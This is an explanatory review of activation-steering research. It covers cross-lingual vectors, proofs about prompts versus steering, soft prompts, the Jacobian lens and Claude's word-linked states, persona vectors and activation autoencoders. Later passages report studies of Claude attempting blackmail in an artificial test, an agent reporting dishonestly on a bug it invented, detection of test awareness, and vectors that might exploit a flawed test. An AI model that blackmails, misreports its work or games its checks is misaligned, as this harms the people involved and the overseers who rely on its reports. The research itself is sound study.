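A language can be a good source of steering vectors but a poor target for them, as Bengali was for Qwen3-8B. Bengali vectors raised the model's rate of using a requested figure of speech in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, but vectors from other languages lowered its rate in Bengali by 0.6 points. When prompted to use the figure of speech, the model did so in 20.8% of Bengali texts, so it had some ability that the vectors failed to bring out. Ministral, which reached 61.1% when prompted in Bengali, also responded better there to vectors from other languages. Transfer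 therefore seems to depend partly on how well the model writes the target language.

### Nearly parallel vectors that still fail

The results for sentiment show the same thing more clearly. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, built one vector from lists of positive and negative English words and another from lists that combined 11 languages. They tested both on three small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. A continuation counted as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt.

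The English and Javanese sentiment directions were almost parallel in all three models, but the English vector seldom worked in Javanese.

| Model | Cosine similarity of English and Javanese directions | Success of the English vector in English | Success of the English vector in Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.983 | 95.0% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.968 | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.912 | 44.5% | 10.2% |

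Only 29.9% of Llama's steered Javanese continuations were in Javanese, so much of the problem was that the model didn't stay in the language. GPT-4.1, which judged the sentiment, was also less reliable in Javanese than in English, but its errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Differences in vector length, which cosine similarity ignores, may be another part of the problem. In Gemma, the vector built from 11 languages was about 2.5 times as long as one built from Javanese words alone. A steering strength that is ordinary for English may therefore be very large for Javanese. At the highest strengths, some outputs became incoherent, which Laurent and colleagues call "linguistic collapse".

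The combined vector was shorter than the English one and generally did a little better in languages with fewer resources. In Gemma, it raised success from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa. Length explains only part of this improvement. In Hausa, an English vector with the same length and strength as the combined one reached 56.1%, about a third of the gain. But in Chinese, the combined vector lowered Qwen's success from 53.4% to 48.0%.

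Similarity in direction thus doesn't reliably predict how well a vector will transfer. The sentiment vectors were nearly parallel but often failed. The assistant axes diverged much more, yet the choice between them changed the results by only about two points. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but either is reason enough to test a vector on actual replies.

### Vectors for a language itself

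A vector can also represent a language instead of a trait. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, used such vectors when a model had to answer a question in one language after seeing worked examples in English. They computed each vector by subtracting the average activation for English text from the average for the same text in the other language. They then added it to the activations of the English examples to try to make them more like examples in the language of the question.

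They compared several vectors on school mathematics problems in 12 languages, using Llama-3.1-8B and giving every vector the same length.

| Vector added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01% |
| Random | 62.43% |
| Most distant language | 62.10% |
| Nearest language | 63.59% |
| The question's own language | 65.87% |

The own-language vector raised accuracy by 4.86 points, but a random vector raised it by 1.42, so only about 3.4 points of the gain can be credited to the vector's language. The random vector's gain may be chance, or almost any disturbance of the English examples may help the model a little. The vector from the most distant language did no better than a random one, so these vectors depend much more on their source language than the metaphor vectors do.

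The smaller differences are uncertain. The scores move in steps of 1.19 points, which corresponds to 84 test questions per language, so the own-language vector beat the nearest language's vector by about two questions in each language. The overall gain is more certain, averaging 5.29 points over three repetitions with different examples, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.04 to 7.77.

Similarity between languages matters here, probably because the vector is meant to tell languages apart. Hindi and Urdu had the most similar vectors, followed by Catalan and Galician. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) had already found better transfer between similar languages in older models, using vectors that shifted other languages towards English.

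The vectors carried over better between tasks than between languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors from a test of whether one sentence follows from another raised mathematics accuracy from 73.64% to 77.04%, slightly above the 76.53% reached with vectors from mathematics problems. A language vector seems to depend more on the language it came from than on the subject of the text.

### How far a vector is free of its language

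A steering vector for a broad trait depends little enough on its source language to be worth trying in another. The best evidence is that a vector averaged from other languages increased figurative writing in German without any German examples. The right strength and threshold carry over less easily. A developer could reasonably start with one English vector for several languages, then set the strength separately for each and have someone who reads the language check the replies.

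Most of these experiments can't show whether a vector points in the wrong direction or is just too weak or too strong. A clearer test would scale the English vector in each language until it changed the trait as much as that language's own vector, then compare how much each one reduced fluency and accuracy. If the reductions were equal, it would hardly matter that the vector came from English. If the English vector reduced them more, its direction would be the likely cause, and a separate vector for each language would be worth the extra work.

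## Whether a prompt can reproduce the effect of steering

A developer can make a model's replies more cheerful with a steering vector or with a sentence in the prompt. But Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. Their proof doesn't rule out a prompt that makes the model write the same words.

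### Why steered activations match no prompt

A vocabulary has a finite number of tokens and a prompt has a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Even without a maximum length, prompts would be countable, meaning one could number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on. Activations vary continuously, so no such numbering could cover all their possible values. At a given layer, prompts can therefore produce only scattered points in the space of possible activations.

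Different prompts also produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this holds with probability one for models that start with random weights and are trained in the usual way. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared an activation. A designer could still force an exception by giving two words the same input vector.

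The last step is to add a steering vector. A toy model might have single numbers as activations and only three possible prompts, which produce 1.3, 2.7 and 4.1. The vector would move the first prompt's activation onto another prompt's only if it were exactly 1.4 or 2.8. A number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either. A real model has far more prompts, and so far more vectors that would produce a match, but they are still isolated points. "Almost surely" means that exceptions are possible but have a total probability of zero.

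### Random, averaged and hand-picked vectors

Real steering vectors aren't random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. A vector built from a single pair of texts would even guarantee a match. If v = a⁺ − a⁻, with a⁺ from a cheerful text and a⁻ from a gloomy one, then

a⁻ + v = a⁺

so steering the gloomy text gives exactly the activation of the cheerful one.

Mishra and colleagues' result for mean-difference vectors therefore requires at least two texts in each group. It also assumes that the texts are not all the same length and that no position has the same token in every text of a group. Chat formatting breaks the last assumption as written, because it puts the same tokens at the start and end of every text. This probably doesn't matter, because the formatting is the same in both groups and should cancel out in the difference.

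To prove the result, they treat the gap between a steered activation ã and another prompt's activation a′ as a function of the model's weights θ:

g(θ) = |a′(θ) − ã(θ)|²

A match means that g is zero. Because the model consists of smooth operations and the vector is built from averages of activations, g is what mathematicians call a real-analytic function. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, as a line on a page has no area. A single example of weights that leave a gap rules out the first possibility, and Mishra and colleagues construct such examples by hand. In one, they set everything to zero except the vectors that mark a token's position, so activations depend only on the length of the text. Random starting weights almost surely fall outside a set with no volume, and training doesn't move them onto it.

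Someone could still force a match at one token by setting the vector to the exact difference between two prompts' activations there. But steering adds the same vector at every token, and Mishra and colleagues proved that the activations almost surely differ again at the next one.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, each with about 0.5 to 1 billion weights. They first used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary until one gives the right activation. It keeps that token and does the same at the next position.

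SipIt recovered every prompt from ordinary activations, and the recovered tokens' activations were at a distance of about zero from the ones it was given. When the activations were steered, it failed at the first token for every prompt in all three models, because even the closest token's activation was far away. For example, when asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, Llama normally recommended clear goals, strong skills and a good network, but with a vector for a malicious persona it advised against wasting time on mediocre people. The tokens closest to the steered activations spelled out the original question, which Llama answered with the normal advice.

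The researchers tried every possible first token, so this search is strong evidence that no prompt's activations match from the first token onwards. It could not have found a longer prompt whose activations match only at later tokens.

The second search allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues steered a model with a vector that affects whether it declines a request. They then gave the unsteered model a test question preceded by between 1 and 64 other questions and the steered model's answers to them. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often behaved as it did under steering. But its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and the average distance grew as the researchers added examples. In Qwen and Gemma, the examples didn't bring the activations closer either, though the distance grew only slightly.

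Sixty-four examples change a model's activations in many ways unrelated to the behaviour in question, and the total distance includes all of these changes. Measuring only the movement along the steering vector would better test whether the examples and the vector work similarly.

### How little an exact mismatch can mean

There seems to be no published reply to the proof. However, its theorem for random vectors applies whether a vector transforms the model's reply or has no noticeable effect, which limits what it can tell people who write prompts. This limit is an inference, not a finding from the paper. Suppose someone adds a random vector a billionth as long as the activation. The theorem still applies, so almost surely no prompt produces the resulting activations. But the model would very probably write the same reply as before, and the original prompt would then reproduce the visible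 effect. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can come.

Exactness also means less on a real computer, which rounds numbers. If an activation has 2,000 numbers stored in 16 bits each, it can take at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ values, or about 10⁹⁶³³. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of them must share an activation at the last token. Such pairs could be too rare for any search to find, and their existence doesn't mean that a prompt matches any particular steered activation. But they show that a proof about real numbers doesn't automatically hold for rounded ones. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, although their tests gave similar results on a 4-bit version of Llama.

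The distance between prompted and steered activations therefore has to be measured. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the two on harmless tasks such as translating English words into Spanish. Their prompts contained ten worked examples, with the answers either matched to the right words or shuffled. With the shuffled prompt, they added a steering vector at one layer to restore the correct behaviour.

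| | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector, relative to the natural difference between the two prompts' activations | 26 times | 77 times |
| Effect of the full vector | 82% | 54% |
| Effect of the vector at the natural length | 2% | 1% |
| Effect of copying in the correct prompt's activation at that layer | −2% | 1% |

The effects are percentages of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. The correct examples and the vector both push the model towards the right answer, but the vector's change is far larger than any the examples cause at that layer. Shih and colleagues picked tasks and layers where steering worked well, so these distances may not be typical. In Qwen, some vectors made for other purposes worked at least as well at the same length, which suggests that part of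 the effect there came from a strong push in any of several directions.

### The same words from different activations

A model's reply depends on its activations only through the probabilities of the next tokens. If a prompt gives "sunny" a probability of 80% and a steering vector gives it 75%, software that always picks the most probable token writes "sunny" both times. Two different prompts can also produce identical words, although Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extended Nikolaou and colleagues' proof to show that they almost surely give different probabilities as well as different activations.

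Mishra and colleagues put a steered reply in Llama's prompt and told the model to copy it. Llama copied it word for word, but its activations differed from those of the steered model. Reproducing one reply this way is trivial because the prompt already contains it. To replace the steering vector, a prompt would also have to work on new questions.

Different vectors can also have similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a simple reason. For small changes, a table of numbers J describes how a change in the activation alters the scores of the next tokens. If n is a vector that J turns into zero, then

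J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and adding n to the steering vector v changes nothing visible. They tested the idea on formality, politeness and three other traits by adding random vectors at right angles to v. The average change in the trait was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B, below the customary threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. The added vectors had a length of 1, however, so they may have been small compared with the steering vectors.

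Their most striking finding is that two vectors for sentiment in Llama, built by different methods, gave similar results even though they pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). This is weak evidence that very different vectors can do the same job, because it could also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much.

Going from a prompt to an edit is easier than going from an edit to a prompt, since an edit can take any value. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, showed that under certain conditions, editing one existing token can exactly reproduce what an extra prompt token does to the output of one attention head, a component that takes a weighted average over the tokens it reads. Suppose an existing token has weight 3 and value 2, and an extra token would have weight 1 and value 6. Giving the existing token the combined weight and average value has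 the same effect:

weight = 3 + 1 = 4

value = (3 × 2 + 1 × 6) / 4 = 3

This doesn't contradict Mishra and colleagues, because Zhu and Zhu start with a prompt and choose an edit to fit it. They also match only the output of one layer's attention while holding the other activations fixed, and they don't claim a match across the whole model. Heyman and Vandeputte also worked in this easier direction when they trained vectors to imitate prompts.

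### Soft prompts and their nearest words

A soft prompt is a list of vectors that a model receives in place of the input vectors for words. Researchers train these vectors on examples of a task while leaving the model's weights unchanged, and the trained vectors usually don't match those of any word. Mishra and colleagues' proof doesn't cover soft prompts because they can vary continuously. In preliminary trials, the team trained soft prompts of up to 15 vectors and could not reproduce steered replies, but longer prompts or better training might.

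Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tried to read soft prompts by finding the words closest to each vector. The five nearest words usually had related meanings, but the sequence made little sense. For prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which were on nature and science, the nearest words often included "science" and "technology".

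Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be completely misleading. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large to do a classification task and, at the same time, to stay close to an unrelated text:

total loss = task loss + γ × distance from the text

The number γ sets how much closeness to the chosen text counts. The experiment used 62 texts on each of five tasks. For judging whether film reviews were positive, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 98% on average, while accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%. A prompt that sorts film reviews could therefore look like an instruction to write a question. This is also a reason for caution about Mishra and colleagues' nearest-token test, in which the nearest tokens spelled out the original career question. A prompt with quite different words might still have produced the steered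 advice.

Later results are mixed on how much of a soft prompt's effect words can capture. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that making trained prompts for GPT-2 easier to interpret made them worse at their task. But *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that in a model for images and text, replacing each trained vector with its nearest word kept most of the improvement. This result may differ from that of Khashabi and colleagues because they deliberately trained their prompts towards unrelated words.

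Nearest words are also a crude translation. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to describe soft prompts in ordinary language. When used as prompts, these descriptions kept an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance. The other 68% could have been lost because words can't express everything in a soft prompt, or equally because the translator was poor, since it had only 539 general tasks to learn from.

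Hu and colleagues came closest to recovering a written prompt from steering. They gave a model a favourite animal, either through a prompt or with a steering vector, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a soft prompt that made the ordinary model likely to write the same numbers, and asked the model to put that soft prompt into words. A search kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers.

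When the preference had come from a prompt, 18 of 20 recovered prompts for Qwen2.5-7B named the right animal. With the recovered prompts, the model named that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts and 5% for the default one. When the preference had come from a vector, the method sometimes succeeded but was much less reliable across three models and nine animals. In roughly a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but chose another that predicted the numbers better. The vector had apparently changed more than the favourite animal, so the prompt closest to its overall effect did not always describe the preference.

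## Where words remain in control by internal states

Adding a vector to a model's activations takes no written instruction, but the activations may be tied to words, and people may need words to make and test the vector. The best evidence that some activations are tied to words comes from Anthropic, where Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in Claude's activations that each correspond to one token, usually a word, and carry some of the model's unwritten reasoning (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

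### How the Jacobian lens finds a direction for a word

Unlike the logit lens, which ignores the remaining layers, the Jacobian lens estimates what those layers would do before it applies the output layer. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that describes how much each output of a calculation moves when each input moves slightly. Here the input is the residual stream h at layer l and position t, and the output is the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average the table over positions and 1,000 texts:

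Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Leaving out a normalisation step, the score of a word w is then

z = u · (Jₗh)

where u is the output layer's vector for w. Comparing h with the vector v = Jₗᵀu gives the same score, so v is the word's direction at that layer. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, a small push along v raises the word's score faster, on average, than an equal push in any other direction.

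Suppose a middle layer stores the idea of a spider in the first of two numbers, and later layers move it to the second, where the output layer reads it. The activation is (4, 0) and the output vector for "spider" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first moves the 4 to the second position, which gives (0, 4) and a score of 4.

Because the lens averages effects across texts, it finds only directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word, now or later. If a direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, the effects cancel and the lens does not detect it.

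### Swapping one word for another

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. For example, amounts of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5. The model then answered "6".

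They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, so the "spider" direction probably did not work only because it contained a trace of "8".

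A single swap can also affect several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words, so this kind of control would work much better for some concepts than others.

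A concept's direction can be found without the lens. For 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate step by averaging activations from prompts that implied that step. They then split each vector into a word-linked part, made of at most 25 word directions, and a remainder. The word-linked part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
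|---|---|
| Word-linked part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word-linked part held fixed | 6% |

The remainder evidently worked mostly by making later layers recreate the word-linked part. This is the strongest evidence that words have a special role in the model's silent reasoning, because the researchers found the original vectors without the lens.

### Passages that stayed Spanish

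In another experiment, Claude read a short passage whose language the text never named. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
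| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether it switches language, when one sentence is in French | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to questions like the first four changed to match the swap almost every time, but the swap had little effect on the other two tasks. The lens showed the name of the language at similar rates in every task, so reading the activations could not have revealed which tasks depended on it.

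A simpler explanation for the fluent Spanish is that the model may have attended to the passage and continued in the same language. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the question's tokens and left the passage's activations unchanged.

A related test avoids this problem by making the swap at every token. The model read 11 passages with lines of regular length. In one case, it answered 46 when asked how long a line was, and 65 after a swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. When it only had to continue the text, the lens showed no numbers and the swap didn't move the line breaks. Since the model still broke its lines at about the right place, it must have tracked their length in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

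### What written instructions change

Instructions can change these word-linked states without changing how the model represents the text it is reading. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, the word "python" became much stronger in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, with its word-linked part removed, hardly moved. Across four such tests, which also covered verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, text that had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, while the instruction moved it by about one at most. Editing the activations might change the part that the instruction did not, but the researchers did not test whether that would be useful.

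Training can put words into these states as well. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on model-written reflections based on Anthropic's ethical principles. In later tests, nobody asked it to reflect. In 27 cases where an agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score when reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Nobody wrote an instruction when the model ran, but the effect came from training on written reflections, and most of it depended on word-linked states.

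### What the lens leaves out

The lens looks for states that dispose a model to say words, so it is unsurprising that it finds some. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that it favours directions along which small changes grow consistently as they pass through the model. They take no position on whether such directions form a workspace. The lens can miss a state that matters only in a few contexts or has no one-token name. When Claude read a story that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, for example, the lens showed the fragment "black".

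Most of Claude's internal activity lies outside the word-linked part. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would. At most about 15% of the features that a sparse autoencoder found lined up with word directions, not counting those that simply produce the next word. Many of the others handle details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

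A small share of the variance can still matter a great deal. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Even when they did this across many layers, performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely declined, but accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Translation also became much worse than that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Translating a Spanish text therefore seems to depend on these states much more than continuing one does.

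Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the workspace as consisting almost entirely of words, and suggests this is because Claude can only write words. If that is right, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace. The current lens could not find that part, because it scores only items in the vocabulary.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model, so those findings are probably not unique to Claude. According to *J-Space* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache saw strong evidence that information becomes available for many uses at once. They also stressed that these states are a sparse set of directions in units the model also uses for everything else, whereas they propose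 that the brain uses dedicated neurons.

The interventions call for more caution than the readings. A word's direction only approximates the model's own representation of the concept, so removing it may leave some of the concept behind and disturb something else. Removing it may also stop the model from writing the word. In a blackmail test, removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The share of runs in which Claude wrote that the situation was a test also fell from 71% to 3%. Claude reasons in writing before it acts in this test, so the absence of those statements may explain part of the increase in blackmail.

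### Whether the words belong to one language

A state linked to an English word can control an answer in another language. When Claude gave the opposite of 小 ("small") in Chinese, the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The lens also showed "Chinese", so this model, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, seems to store meaning partly separately from the output language.

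But the words in such readings are not always English, even when all of the model's input is. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) played 948 clips to Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts sound as well as text. They applied the logit lens to the activations for the sound and recorded the top-ranked word at each position and middle layer. Of 863,770 readings, 52.6% were English words and 38.5% were Chinese. No other language exceeded 4.3%.

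On one clip, the idea of music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The Chinese word for music, *yīnyuè*, ranked first somewhere in 30% of the music clips and 6% of the others, so the Chinese words were not just frequent tokens that the lens shows everywhere.

A count of top-ranked words can make one shared state look like switching between two languages, so the percentages don't mean that the model spends 38.5% of its time thinking in Chinese. In an imagined model whose activations have two numbers, the first number could stand for the idea of music, and the output vectors could be (1, 0.1) for "music" and (1, −0.1) for *yīnyuè*. The activation (5, 1) gives scores of 5.1 and 4.9, so the lens shows English. The activation (5, −1) reverses the scores, so the lens shows Chinese, although the first number is still 5.

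Fan and colleagues favour such a shared state. They also showed that the model uses its middle-layer activations. When they removed the sound and copied in those activations from the run with sound, the model recovered the correct answer for 9 of 10 clips. But they copied the whole activation, so the result can't show whether its English or Chinese side mattered. A better test would be to swap *yīnyuè* for another Chinese word and check the English answer.

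Claude contains components that combine a shared meaning with a particular language. Gurnee and colleagues describe one that responds to "water" in several languages together with common French words, and then promotes the French word *eau*. The "water" part of its input is linked to words, but not to any one language. The relations between concepts may not depend on text, since *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports that language and vision models arrange concepts similarly, apart from a rotation.

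### The words behind a persona vector

Even if a model's internal states belonged to no language, people would still use words to decide what to change. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it automates nearly the whole procedure for traits such as flattery.

The method starts with the name of the trait and a short description. From these, a language model writes a set of questions, a guide for scoring answers, and pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions with both kinds of prompt, and another language model scores the answers. The researchers keep the answers that followed the prompt, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and take the difference between the two groups' means as a vector. They then steer the model with this vector on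 new questions and score the results in the same way.

The procedure therefore uses words to name the trait, produce the contrasting texts, select the answers and judge the outcome. This makes it easy to apply to a new trait, but it can hide a mistake. If the description of flattery is mostly about praise, the vector may add praise without making the model more likely to agree with a user's errors. A judge using the same description could still report success. A separate test, such as whether the model accepts false statements from users, would be more likely to catch the problem.

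A persona vector already has a name, so nobody has to label it afterwards, but researchers can use the Jacobian lens to check whether the name fits. Yoo and colleagues used the lens to rank the top words for their assistant axes and to find a small set of word directions that together approximated an axis.

People who label a feature by reading example texts can get it wrong. One sparse autoencoder feature in Claude responded most strongly to passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the Hubble constant, so a person might well label it "technical writing". The lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and Gurnee and colleagues found that the feature responded to hoax science papers and to the artificial blackmail test. Suppressing it reduced the number of runs in which Claude said the blackmail scenario was a test from 28 to 10 out of 50. The label made no difference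 to what the feature did, but anyone who trusted "technical writing" would have used the feature for the wrong purpose.

### Directions without labels and directions from a reward

A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without anyone naming a trait first. *J-Space* points out that people assign the meanings after training. The Jacobian lens doesn't need human labels either, but each of its directions comes with a token from the vocabulary, so words are already involved when it builds the direction.

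Another method is to search for the vector that changes later activations the most. If J describes the effect of small changes on a later layer, the search looks for the vector v of a fixed length that maximizes |Jv|. Suppose J triples the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone. A vector of length 1 then has the largest effect when it is (1, 0). This calculation doesn't use a named trait, a pair of opposing texts or a judge. Mack and Turner used a search of this kind in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), then had to read the steered model's output to find out what each vector did.

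A numerical reward can replace that reading when a program can measure success. The model writes replies with the current vector v, a program gives each reply a reward R, and training changes v in proportion to

(R − average R) × ∇ log P(reply)

The last term is the change in v that would make the reply more likely. If the average reward is 0.4, a correct answer with a reward of 1 has a weight of 0.6 and becomes more likely, while a wrong answer with a reward of 0 has a weight of −0.4 and becomes less likely. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii and colleagues, 2025) used rewards on mathematics problems to train vectors, leaving the model's parameters unchanged.

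| Direction | Choosing the goal | Building the direction | Finding out what it does | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector | Name and description | Opposing prompts and answers | The trait's name serves as a label | Written scoring guide |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | No goal needed | Ordinary text without labels | People or models describe it in words | Depends on the use |
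| Largest change in later activations | No goal needed | Prompts, but no labels | People read the replies | Depends on the use |
| Vector trained on a reward | A rule for the reward | Problems, replies and numbers | Not needed in order to use it | A program can check the answers |

The reward comes closest to control without words, but only for goals that a program can measure, such as the number of words in a reply or whether an answer matches the correct one. For warmth or honesty, someone would have to describe what earns a high reward or have people rate examples. Ratings can be plain numbers, but the raters would still need to know what they were rating. Even a reward for correct answers doesn't determine how the vector produces them. The vector might lead the model to check its work carefully or to exploit a flaw in the test, and people would probably need to read some replies to tell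 which.

### Turning activations back into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, offer another way to check what an activation contains. One model turns an activation h into a written description, and another uses only that description to produce an estimate ĥ. Training tries to make the error small:

error = |h − ĥ|²

The description can be a full sentence, so it can express relations that the Jacobian lens shows only as separate words. *VERS* edits a written explanation of activations to make a steering vector, which shows that such text can also be used for control.

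A small error doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose the two models came to use "the user is calm" for activations that represent anger. The second model could rebuild those activations perfectly, but a person reading the sentence would believe the opposite of the truth. Gurnee and colleagues note that training the two models together increases the risk of invented content. Their alternative trains the second model in advance and then freezes it. They expect this to produce less invented content, but it accounts for only 31% of the variance in the activations, after rescaling.

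The two kinds of reading sometimes agree. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of being tested. Gurnee and colleagues then scored flagged and unflagged positions by how strongly the Jacobian lens showed "fictional" and "simulation". A random flagged position would outscore a random unflagged one about 85% of the time.

The autoencoder and the Jacobian lens gave different readings of a case in which a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning and Claude replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder, Claude represented the user as Russian from the start of the message. The lens showed nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka". An automated investigator scored 9.9 out of 10 on this case with the autoencoder and 6.0 with the lens, but the answers it was graded against came from the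 earlier autoencoder study, so the scores can't show which reading was right. A better test would be to remove the supposed Russian state before "vodka" and check whether Claude still replied in Russian, because the result wouldn't depend on either tool's description.
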